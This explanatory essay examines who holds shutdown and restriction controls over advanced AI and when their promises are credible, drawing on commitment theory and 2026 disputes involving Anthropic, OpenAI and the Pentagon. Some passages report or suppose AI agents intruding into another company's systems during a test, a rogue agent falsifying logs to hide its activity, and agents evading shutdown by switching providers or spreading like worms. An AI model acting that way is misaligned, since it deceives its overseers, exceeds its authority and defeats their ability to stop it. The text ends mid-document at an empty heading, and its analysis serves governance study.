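# Who Holds the Safety Controls on Advanced AI, and Whether They Can Be Trusted With Them

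## What it means to hold a safety control for others

The people who control the computers an advanced AI system runs on can stop the system, restrict it or decline to release it. Most of the people it could harm can do none of this, and they depend on a developer, a cloud company, a regulator or someone else to act for them, much as people below a dam depend on whoever works its gates. Who should hold these powers became a political question in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as browsers and computer accounts) broke into another company's network during a test.

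A *safety-critical control* is a power over an AI system whose use or neglect can prevent or cause serious harm. The *custodian* is the party that holds the control and that others expect to use it on their behalf. A *beneficiary* is a party that relies on the custodian and cannot use the control itself. Neither role requires an agreement. A company that keeps a model on its own servers is the custodian of an off switch even if it never promised to use the switch, and a beneficiary may never have heard of the company.

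### Where the weights are

Whether any custodian can stop a model depends on who has its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model stays on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this lets the developer do: monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the model and retire it. If the developer rents the servers from a cloud company, that company can also cut off the model.

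An installed model is a copy that a customer licenses from the developer and runs on machines of the customer's choosing. The licence may forbid certain uses, but it gives the developer no technical means of shutting the model down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's weights, retrains the model for cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a rented data centre. The developer has no operational control over the agent or the hardware. Unless the software or chips require renewed permission to keep running, only the firm and the data centre's owner can stop the agent.

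Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The release is irreversible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because the developer cannot recall the copies. Users also retrain the copies, remove their safeguards and upload the results, which leaves the developer no single version to withdraw. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes decisions before release more important.

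Public weights also limit what stopping a hosted model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, less than a year ahead of the leading public ones on prominent tests. So if a developer withdraws a hosted model because of what it can do, a public model may be able to do the same within months.

### The main controls

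The table lists the controls that matter most and the party that can use each of them.

| Control | What it does | Hosted model | Installed model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model | Takes it out of service | Developer or cloud provider | Customer or its data centre | Each operator, for its own copy |
| Cutting off users | Closes access for particular people or groups | Developer | Customer, for its own users | Each operator, for its own users |
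| Disabling a capability | Filters outputs, removes tools or retrains the model | Developer | Customer | Each operator, for its own copy |
| Approving a release | Settles whether a model goes out at all | Developer, or a body with power over it | The same, before delivery | The same, once only |
| Holding the weights | Keeps other parties from running copies | Developer | Developer and customer | Nobody |
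| Licensing chips | Lets chips run only with continuing permission | Licence issuer, if the chips support it | The same | The same |

Most of these controls can be applied in degrees. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes controls for hosted models ranging from blocking individual users, through hourly limits on requests and bans on high-stakes applications, to deleting the model. In one of its scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit and users exploit the change to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. If it could only have shut the model off entirely, it would have had to cut off those customers too in order to stop the campaign.

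### Five tasks, often in different hands

Somebody has to detect a danger, decide to act, carry out the decision, check that it took effect, and restore service. O'Brien and colleagues assign most of this work to a single security team at the developer, with outsiders perhaps certifying the repair before service resumes. In the events of 2026, the work was less clearly divided.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. The government had pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The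 stop was much wider than the order because the government made the decision and Anthropic, a separate party with different tools, carried it out.

A month later, the split was different. Some seven hundred agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and stopped it on its own machines, but it didn't know where the attack came from and couldn't reach the agents at their source. OpenAI, which ran the agents, traced the attack to them four days later.

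Verification is easy to overlook. Customers can see that a hosted model has stopped answering them, but they cannot see whether the developer still runs it internally. Records may not settle the question either. In the scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent gives the firm falsified logs, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Lawmakers give restoration even less attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

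### A hospital group

In a hypothetical case, a group of twelve hospitals buys software that sorts incoming scans by urgency and drafts discharge letters. The software company has no model of its own, and its product sends every request to a model that an AI developer hosts. Then the developer updates the model, and the draft letters begin to leave out some patients' drug allergies.

The developer can reverse the update or withdraw the model for all its customers. The software company can turn off the letters or send the requests to another model. The hospital group's head of IT can disconnect the software from the patient records, which protects only the group's own patients. The patients have no such control and probably do not know that a model is involved.

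A nurse or pharmacist who compares a letter with a chart is most likely to notice the fault, while the developer may never see the chart. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) describes the same gap in banking, where the vendor often has the power to spot a problem, take a system offline and report it, but the bank answers to the regulator. In a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Duffus and May's employer, Wolters Kluwer, about 72% named either kill switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures as the area where they felt least prepared. That figure deserves some caution because Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks, but the contractual problem is real. A head of IT who has the title of owner has no authority over the vendor's system unless the contract grants it.

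If nobody acts, a patient goes home with a prescription for a drug that could kill them. The hospitals face the claims, and the clinicians who signed the letters may take the blame.

Now suppose the model never had this fault, but the developer withdraws it on a Friday night because of a mistaken report that criminals are using it to write malware. Without it, radiologists read scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed on the brain waits behind forty routine cases. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries, and the risk grows as more organisations rely on these systems. Hospitals can reduce it by rehearsing a manual procedure. Duffus and May argue that without a tested fallback, managers may be unwilling to use the shutdown switch at all.

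If the hospitals had been running an installed copy, the false malware report would not have affected them, because the developer could not have switched their copy off. But the developer also could not have repaired the allergy fault until somebody at the hospitals installed the correction.

Hospitals can also depend on a control over a model they never bought. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a rogue agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and those hospitals have no contract with anyone who could stop it.

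### Failure to act and wrongful use

A custodian can let its beneficiaries down in two ways. It can fail to use the control when the agreed conditions are met (*failure to act*), or it can use the control when they are not met or for its own ends (*wrongful use*).

Even the simplest stop device can cause harm through neglect or misuse, as Perez shows with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Pressing the same button without cause can also injure people by halting the steps under them.

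Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 entries he retained, no stop occurred. That share does not measure how often custodians neglected their duty. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for harms such as fraud and deepfakes was mostly legal authority, and for vehicles and robots it was mostly the technical means. The database also collects harms, so it would rarely include a stop that came early enough to prevent one.

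A custodian may also see the danger clearly and still not use the control, because shutting down a data centre interrupts service to every customer in it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA TODAY in September 2026 that people are very unlikely to use a kill switch if they are not liable for leaving it alone. Theories of commitment deal with whether a promise can outweigh the incentive not to act.

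A safety control can be used wrongly even if its custodian isn't corrupt. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to, after changing his display name to match the owner's. Precautions against wrongful use often make a failure to act in time more likely, and vice versa. A password and a second signature would have kept the stranger out, but they would also slow down a legitimate owner in an emergency.

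### Why beneficiaries do not hold the switch themselves

Lack of expertise is one obstacle to letting everyone at risk press the button, as they can on the escalator. In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that the way around its safeguards was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities, but the government was not persuaded. Both had specialists on staff and still could not agree on whether the evidence justified a stop, so a hospital patient has little hope of judging it.

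Some of the evidence also has to stay secret, because a working method for defeating a model's safeguards is both the best proof that the model is unsafe and what an attacker needs. Sharing the model's weights with everyone who might want to guard them would destroy the control.

Speed also matters, because an automated system can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern, and consulting the public takes even longer. Vermeer makes a similar point about government officials. He says a stop has to be quick and well founded, and thinks a model's operator is better placed than officials to manage both.

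Beneficiaries want different things, which is probably the hardest obstacle to holding a safety control on their behalf. A hospital group may need the model on while a utility under attack from agents running on the same model needs it off. The model would seldom run if any beneficiary could stop it, but requiring all of them to agree would mean nobody ever stopped it.

Beneficiaries can still do part of the work. The nurse can detect problems, and the head of IT can cut the hospitals' own connection to the model, but in their positions they cannot stop it for everyone else.

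### Why there is no single switch for all AI

Kill switch bills reached the US Congress in the summer of 2026, and reporters spent much of that autumn asking specialists whether such a switch could exist. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer says a cutoff at one site is "probably technically trivial", since an operator can unplug a cable, but calls a worldwide cutoff almost impossible.

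The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that if an agent spread itself like a computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device. The copies would also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

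An agent can also get around a shutoff by switching suppliers. It consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that keeps its memory, calls the model and acts on the output. The law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA TODAY that a harness may take only 20 to 30 lines of code, and that when one supplier cuts it off it can switch to a second, then a third, then a foreign one. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. He may be right about the guarantee, but each supplier that hosts a model can still close the agent's account, and losing several suppliers in an afternoon makes the agent a smaller problem.

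Large services also run across many data centres, with backup systems designed to survive an outage, so there is no single point from which to shut them down, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally and advised companies to control the agents they run.

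Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall the proposal that comes closest to a universal switch: each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. The authorities could stop only the chips that manufacturers had built to require the message. If the messages stopped everywhere, by mistake or on purpose, hospitals would lose the AI that sorts their scans, and everything else running on those chips would stop too.

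## When a custodian's promise can be believed

When a custodian promises to use its control, it usually has nothing to lose by keeping the promise. That changes when someone reports a danger and acting on the report would cut off paying customers. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others can believe because the promiser either cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory by studying bargains, royal debts and the regulation of utilities. The theory applies fairly well to safety controls, although the people these controls protect are often in a weaker position than a king's creditors were.

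### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000. It is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. If he merely announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

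The weak point is that the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, while threatening to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third person would then get nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

Safety promises have the same weak point. A developer might promise a regulator to withdraw a model used in hospitals if a certain fault appears. If it does, the developer can ask for a waiver, and the regulator may be glad to grant one because it would also get complaints about the outage. The patients whom the promise was meant to protect take no part in that decision.

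When a promise is made directly to another party, that party needs some way to enforce it. Schelling points out that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. He contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would promise to stay silent, but he has no way to bind himself, so a deal that both want falls through. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks.

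Economists call a pledge of this kind a *hostage*, meaning something of value that the promiser loses by breaking his word. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, connects such pledges to specialised investments that are hard to reverse, and treats them as reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. The usual modern hostage is a deposit of money, which discourages a breach and can compensate the victims if one happens anyway. A custodian's willingness to make the deposit can also be evidence that it intends to keep its promise, since a company that expects to break its promise has more reason to refuse.

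Pledging something of value to back a promise works only if the other side would really take it after a breach. If a government could collect a fine only by bankrupting the company that runs the models in its own hospitals, the company may reasonably doubt that the government would collect it. The opposite danger is that whoever holds the pledged money invents a breach to keep it.

### A simple condition

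These ideas fit into one line. A self-interested custodian keeps its word when

g < p(L + F)

where *g* is what it gains by breaking the promise, *p* is the chance that others detect the breach and trace it to the custodian, *L* is the penalty, and *F* is the future business it would lose. The right-hand side is the loss that the custodian can expect on average. If the gain is larger, breaking the promise pays.

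For example, a developer might promise to withdraw a model if it finds a dangerous fault. Withdrawal would cost it $100 million in sales, so *g* is $100 million. If it ignored the fault and was found out, it would pay a $50 million penalty and lose $300 million in future business from customers. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × $350 million, or $70 million, which is less than *g*, so the promise can't be believed. If the chance is 0.4, the expected loss is $140 million and the promise can be believed. The expected loss equals *g* when the chance of discovery is about 0.29.

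Legislators who cannot improve detection could raise the penalty instead. If *p* stays at 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million, four times the original, for the promise to hold.

The probability of detection, *p*, is harder to estimate than the example suggests, because a neglected danger often causes no harm. Suppose an ignored fault has a 10% chance of causing visible harm, and investigators would trace that harm to the developer's decision 80% of the time. Unless someone inside talks, *p* is then only 0.08 and the expected loss is $28 million. But every customer would notice a wrongful shutdown within minutes, and even if the custodian gave a false reason, it could not hide the act. A custodian's promise not to abuse a control can therefore be believable even when its promise to use the control in time is not.

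The future business *F* also depends on who suffers from the breach. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had expanded their operations and could supply him with money. He gave up little future credit by ruining lenders he no longer needed. In the hospital case, the patients were never the developer's customers, so the developer loses business over their injuries only if the hospitals, or the software company in between, leave.

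### A king who could break his word

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan, and then he stopped paying interest. The lenders did not get their principal back until 1628, when his son Charles I was king.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this history to compare two ways a ruler can make his promises believable. He can build a record of keeping his word, or he can accept constraints that prevent him from breaking it. They say the first has very rarely happened, because wars kept putting rulers under financial strain. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about whether he can borrow in ten years.

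The same thing can happen to a company. If the developer in the example is close to bankruptcy, it may value its future business at $40 million instead of $300 million. The penalty and lost business then total $90 million, less than the $100 million it gains by breaking its promise, so the promise fails even if discovery is certain. Reputation therefore gives the least protection when the custodian is close to failing, which is also when it can least afford a shutdown.

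After the Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament also set aside new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the Crown's loans went through the Bank of England, which the lenders owned. If the Crown had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, and the Crown would have had trouble using the money it had just borrowed.

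The king stayed within these limits for two reasons. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, so its threat to remove another was believable. Parliament also gave him something he wanted, enough tax revenue to fight France.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast interpret as a sharp rise in lenders' confidence. The evidence is limited. War with France was the immediate reason the government spent so much more, the debt figures are pieced together from various sources, and the later Stuart kings had also borrowed over a million pounds before a partial default in 1672. But the government's wartime need for money doesn't explain why people lent it, and investors filled the Bank's first subscription in about two weeks.

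Parliament represented wealthy people, including the kind who lent to the Crown, so those who stood to lose from a broken promise could veto breaking it. Patients have no similar veto at a developer. A constraint copied from the English example would have to give one to someone who shares the patients' interests and can understand the evidence well enough to use the veto.

### Where the condition misleads

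The inequality is useful for a custodian that counts costs and that somebody can punish. It goes wrong in several important cases.

Some stakes are too large for any penalty to secure a promise. Courts can take from a company only what it owns, so a company worth $2 billion treats a $50 billion harm much like a $2 billion one. Schelling makes the same point about a contractor with no assets, who may be unable to strike a bargain because he could not pay damages. Breaking a promise could also give a developer a lasting lead over every rival, or give a government control over its opponents, and it is hard to name a fine that would outweigh such a gain. When the stakes are this large, it is safer to design the controls so that the custodian cannot break the promise alone.

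A government may face no penalty for breaking its promise. A minister who shuts down a model because a newspaper uses it faces no penalty unless a court or the voters step in. Raising the statutory fine has no effect if nobody can collect it from the person who broke the rule.

Honest mistakes are another problem. Suppose a custodian pays $50 million for missing a real danger and $5 million for a needless shutdown. If it considers only these penalties, it will stop the model whenever it puts the chance of danger above about 9%, where the two expected penalties are equal. For a model that helps people write advertisements, that may be sensible caution. For one that sorts hospital scans, it could be deadly, because about 91% of shutdowns made at that threshold would be needless and would keep patients waiting. The penalties for failure to act and for wrongful use therefore have to be set together,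 in some proportion to the harm each causes. Raising both penalties would not help a custodian who had looked carefully at ambiguous evidence and guessed wrong.

Finally, some people keep promises even when they lose by doing so. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) uses *intervenors* for people whose ethics rule out corrupt behaviour and who have enough power or standing to restrain others. He thinks they exist, though they may be rare, and gives certain judges as an example. The inequality understates how far such people can be trusted. Designing a safety control around them would still be risky, because beneficiaries cannot easily tell in advance whether someone is an intervenor or only pretending to be, and the next person to hold the job may not be one.

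### Agents and trustees

A custodian that expects to be tempted can hand the control to somebody else, as governments have long done. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, observes that a democratic legislature cannot bind the next one, so its promises are always open to reversal. Once an electricity company has built a power station, it cannot move it, so politicians can win votes by holding prices too low to recover the station's cost. A company that foresees this will not build. A promise not to hold prices down is easier to believe if an independent regulator sets them. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states created commissions to regulate utilities, which cities had mostly regulated until then. Some economic historians think the purpose was to stop the cities from imposing terms so harsh that nobody would invest.

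Legislators may also delegate because they lack expertise, want to save time or hope to avoid blame. Majone accepts that the last two reasons have merit but thinks they cannot explain why European governments delegated little in the past and much more by the 1990s. He gives credibility as the main reason.

Whom to appoint depends partly on the reason for delegating. An *agent* carries out the wishes of the person who appointed it. The usual advice is to appoint an agent who shares your aims, which political scientists call the ally principle. A *trustee* receives power to resist the appointer's later wishes on behalf of someone else. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, notes that solving a credibility problem means breaking the ally principle. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, argues that the fiduciary principle, under which a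 trustee owes its duty to the beneficiaries, should be central to how societies govern bodies that do not answer directly to voters.

A developer's head of safety is normally an agent. That is fine for finding faults, because the chief executive also wants to know about them. But if the chief executive decides to ignore a warning, a head of safety whom he can dismiss can only argue. A trustee would need the power to withdraw the model, and protection from dismissal for using that power. To tell whether a custodian is an agent or a trustee, it is more useful to ask who can dismiss it, overrule it or cut its budget, and how long each would take, than to look at its title.

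Delegating to a trustee makes a promise more credible in an emergency than over a period of years. Whoever created the trustee can usually abolish it, so over years the promise is no firmer than the promise to leave the trustee alone. But if removing the trustee takes six months and a public vote, and a warning needs an answer within the hour, the trustee's answer stands.

A trustee can also turn back into an agent without anyone abolishing it. Majone (2000) worried that the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, was losing credibility as it became more political and more dependent on parliament. He recommended handing more of its regulatory work to independent European agencies. Such independence also makes a trustee hard to overrule when it is mistaken. Majone's solution was to make regulators more accountable without reducing their independence. For a safety control,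 this could mean that the trustee publishes its reasons and a court can review them quickly.

### Fixed rules or discretion

A custodian can promise to follow a fixed rule or to use its judgement. Schelling gives the best argument for the rule. He says a threat should leave as little room for discretion as possible, because when the time comes to carry it out, both sides will want to avoid the unpleasant consequences and will use any vagueness to do so.

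He gives an example from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 the agency that ran it announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. But it had never decided how much each country would have received otherwise. Nobody could tell whether a particular sum included a reward or a cut, so the announcement was hard to take seriously.

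A developer that promises to act "promptly" on "serious" risks leaves itself room to decide later what those words mean. It would have less room if it promised to withdraw its discharge-letter feature within one hour of two hospitals confirming that the feature had left out an allergy. Anyone who had the two reports and knew when the feature was withdrawn could check whether the developer complied. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but Schelling thinks precision often requires some arbitrariness. Lawmakers may have to penalise carrying weapons, for instance, because it is easier to observe than the intention to use them.

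A fixed rule can also protect the custodian. Banks put time locks on their vaults so that a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. In the same way, there is little point in bribing or threatening an engineer who cannot release a model alone.

The best argument for discretion is that the person on the spot knows things that whoever wrote the rule did not. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong 1995) studies someone who delegates to a better-informed agent whose tastes may differ from theirs. Limiting the agent's choices restrains an untrustworthy agent, but it also keeps a trustworthy one from making full use of what they know. With AI, that loss could be serious. A rule about dropped allergies does nothing when the model starts doubling doses. An attacker who has read the rule could also forge two hospital reports and switch the feature off.

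Legislators who delegate for the sake of credibility still constrain the trustee. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the Commission, and tried to separate those meant to gain credibility from those meant to gain efficiency. To his surprise, statutory constraints were generally more common in the credibility group. This is a correlation from one legal system, but it suggests that independence and fixed rules can go together.

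For AI, a fixed rule would be sensible where the signs of danger are easy to check and delay is dangerous. In all other cases, the custodian could have the power to stop a model on its own judgement for, say, 48 hours, after which the stop would lapse unless a second body confirmed it. This would let the custodian respond to dangers nobody had foreseen, while limiting a mistaken or malicious stop to two days. The limit would have to be much shorter for hospitals without a working manual procedure.

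### Who guards the guardians

Each penalty in the inequality works as a deterrent only if somebody will impose it. A $50 million fine deters no one if the regulator never collects fines.

Hurwicz explains this with two versions of a game. In the legal game, players can make only the moves that the rules allow. In the true game, they can also make illegal moves, such as lying or taking bribes. Hurwicz rejects the claim, which economists sometimes make, that a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player gains by changing only his own move, enforces itself. His reason is that the claim covers only legal moves. A custodian who would gain nothing from any other legal move may still gain a lot by falsifying a log.

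So the custodian needs a guard. That guard may also be corrupt and need a second guard, who may need a third. Hurwicz, who takes the problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but he gives several reasons to think the problem less hopeless than Juvenal did.

One way out is to use physical devices as guards, which is sometimes possible. An example is the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. He considers this perhaps the least important way out. It may matter more for AI, although somebody still has to install the device, maintain it and decide what should trigger it.

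Another is that the chain can end with the people whom the first guards protect. If police officers are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can remove the supervisors, and they have a reason to because they suffer from the crime. The voters then guard the top of the chain and need no guard themselves. This is harder in AI safety, because voters would have to learn about a neglected warning, understand it and then wait for an election. That process can discipline a government that neglects its duty year after year, but it does little about a single bad decision.

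The guards can also watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes a guard honest. That is a large assumption, since the three guards could agree to share the treasure. He describes similar collusion in a corrupt agency, where staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

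The officials in that story gained by exposing the corruption, while the supervisors had gained by hiding it. What guards stand to gain seems a better basis for choosing them than how many there are. The arrangement in England after 1688 was somewhat similar. The Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent judges limited what either could do to private property. North and Weingast say that Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, and credit the division of powers with keeping Parliament from behaving as he had. An AI developer, its evaluator and its regulator would be poor guards of one another if all three expected to hire from one another and to suffer together from a scandal.

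Even a good arrangement can fail if too many people would rather break the rule. Hurwicz cites Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a law that was never effectively enforced.

### Controls that hardly anyone has used

Beneficiaries would normally judge a custodian by its record, but a custodian that has rarely faced a serious danger has almost no record. Five years without an incident may mean that it was ready throughout, or only that no danger arose. Even if it faced three real dangers, a custodian that acts only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of acting every time.

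Drills can quickly add cases to a custodian's record. A custodian that worked only half the time would have about one chance in a million of passing all twenty of twenty independent drills. Drills can also reveal that a password has expired, that the person on call cannot reach the servers or that the hospitals' manual procedure takes three hours to start, and they let the custodian practise restoring the service.

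An ordinary drill cannot test whether a custodian is willing to shut down a service, because everyone knows the service will be back in ten minutes, which makes *g* in the inequality close to zero. To test willingness, outsiders could choose the date without warning and require the custodian to stop some real traffic, so that it loses something by complying. Some drills should also include a false order, because the agent that shut itself down after a stranger copied its owner's display name would have passed any drill that tested only speed.

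Small real decisions give better evidence than rehearsals. Schelling recommends breaking a large promise into a series of small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may fear paying first. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and both can see the value of continuing. A developer can build a similar record through small decisions that lose it some sales, such as publicly withdrawing one faulty feature or lowering an hourly limit when it said it would.

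The custodian's record will still cover only small stakes. A custodian that intends to break its word once, when the gain is enormous, has good reason to keep its promises until then. For the same reason, Schelling wants the parties to keep each step of an agreement small until the end. A decision about shutting down a model that half the country's hospitals use cannot always be divided this way. When it can't, a record of good behaviour on smaller matters should count for less.

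### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that people should aim to trust only those who are trustworthy, rather than treat more trust as a goal in itself. Because *trust* is an attitude of the beneficiary and *trustworthiness* is a quality of the custodian, either can exist without the other.

An opinion poll about who should control AI measures only how much people trust each party. The results matter because people may ignore a warning or resist a shutdown order if they distrust whoever issued it. But a developer could become more popular by advertising, without changing who can overrule its safety staff, and a careful but unknown regulator might poll badly.

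Lenders rushed to buy into the Bank of England, which showed that they trusted the new arrangement. Whether that trust was justified depended on later payments, which North and Weingast say largely met lenders' expectations well into the following century. Lenders could watch for those payments and move their money. Beneficiaries of most safety controls can see far less, so they need other evidence.

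### Five tests

The following tests check for that evidence. *Ability* comes before the inequality because a willing custodian may still lack the means to act. *Incentive* covers the gain, the penalty and the lost business, and *visibility* covers the chance of detection. *Replaceability* is whether anyone can take the control away from a custodian that has failed. *Remedy* covers what happens to the people harmed, including by an honest mistake. The last column applies each test to the English Crown as a borrower after 1688, using North and Weingast's account.

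| Test | What to ask of a custodian | The Crown after 1688 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can it detect the danger, act in time and restore service? | Parliament voted enough tax to pay the interest |
| Incentive | Does it lose more by breaking its promise than it gains, for failure to act and for wrongful use? | Default would have interrupted its borrowing and risked the throne |
| Visibility | Can outsiders tell whether it acted, and whether it should have? | Parliament audited the spending |
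| Replaceability | Can someone remove it or transfer the control, and how quickly? | Parliament's side had removed two kings, but only through war and revolution |
| Remedy | Can those harmed get the decision reversed or receive compensation? | Independent courts, and from 1698 a fund to cover shortfalls in the taxes set aside for loans |

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. A developer may be able to stop its model in seconds but have a strong incentive to leave it running. A court with no stake in the matter may take a month to decide.

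## AI developers as holders of the off switch

The developer of a hosted model does well on ability, the first of the five tests. It can restrict or withdraw the model without asking anyone. It also knows how it trained the model, and it hears from many customers, so it may notice a pattern that a single hospital would miss.

Customers have to believe that the developer will use these powers when there is real danger and not otherwise. In 2026 the US military decided it could not trust Anthropic not to interfere with its model, even though Anthropic could no longer access the model.

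### What delivery takes away

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic protects the commercial version of its model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It runs software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It also requires customers to accept a usage policy that prohibits certain applications.

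The Department of War (the Pentagon) has used a separate version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic supplies it through partner companies and controls little of this protection once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The effects of training stay in the weights. The monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

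A developer can still affect a customer through limits it set in advance. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, although nobody at Anthropic had chosen to refuse the agency specifically. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

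### Two limits on military use

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed other military work, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

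Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

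The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. Voters and courts can hold a government accountable for how it fights, but they have much less power over a software supplier. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in February that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. Michael later declared that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander under attack might not have time for that call. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

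On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they mean treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

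Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

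Until then, Anthropic's record with the government had been good. While the two limits were in force, the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. That record made little difference once the two disagreed about something both thought important.

### A switch that did not exist

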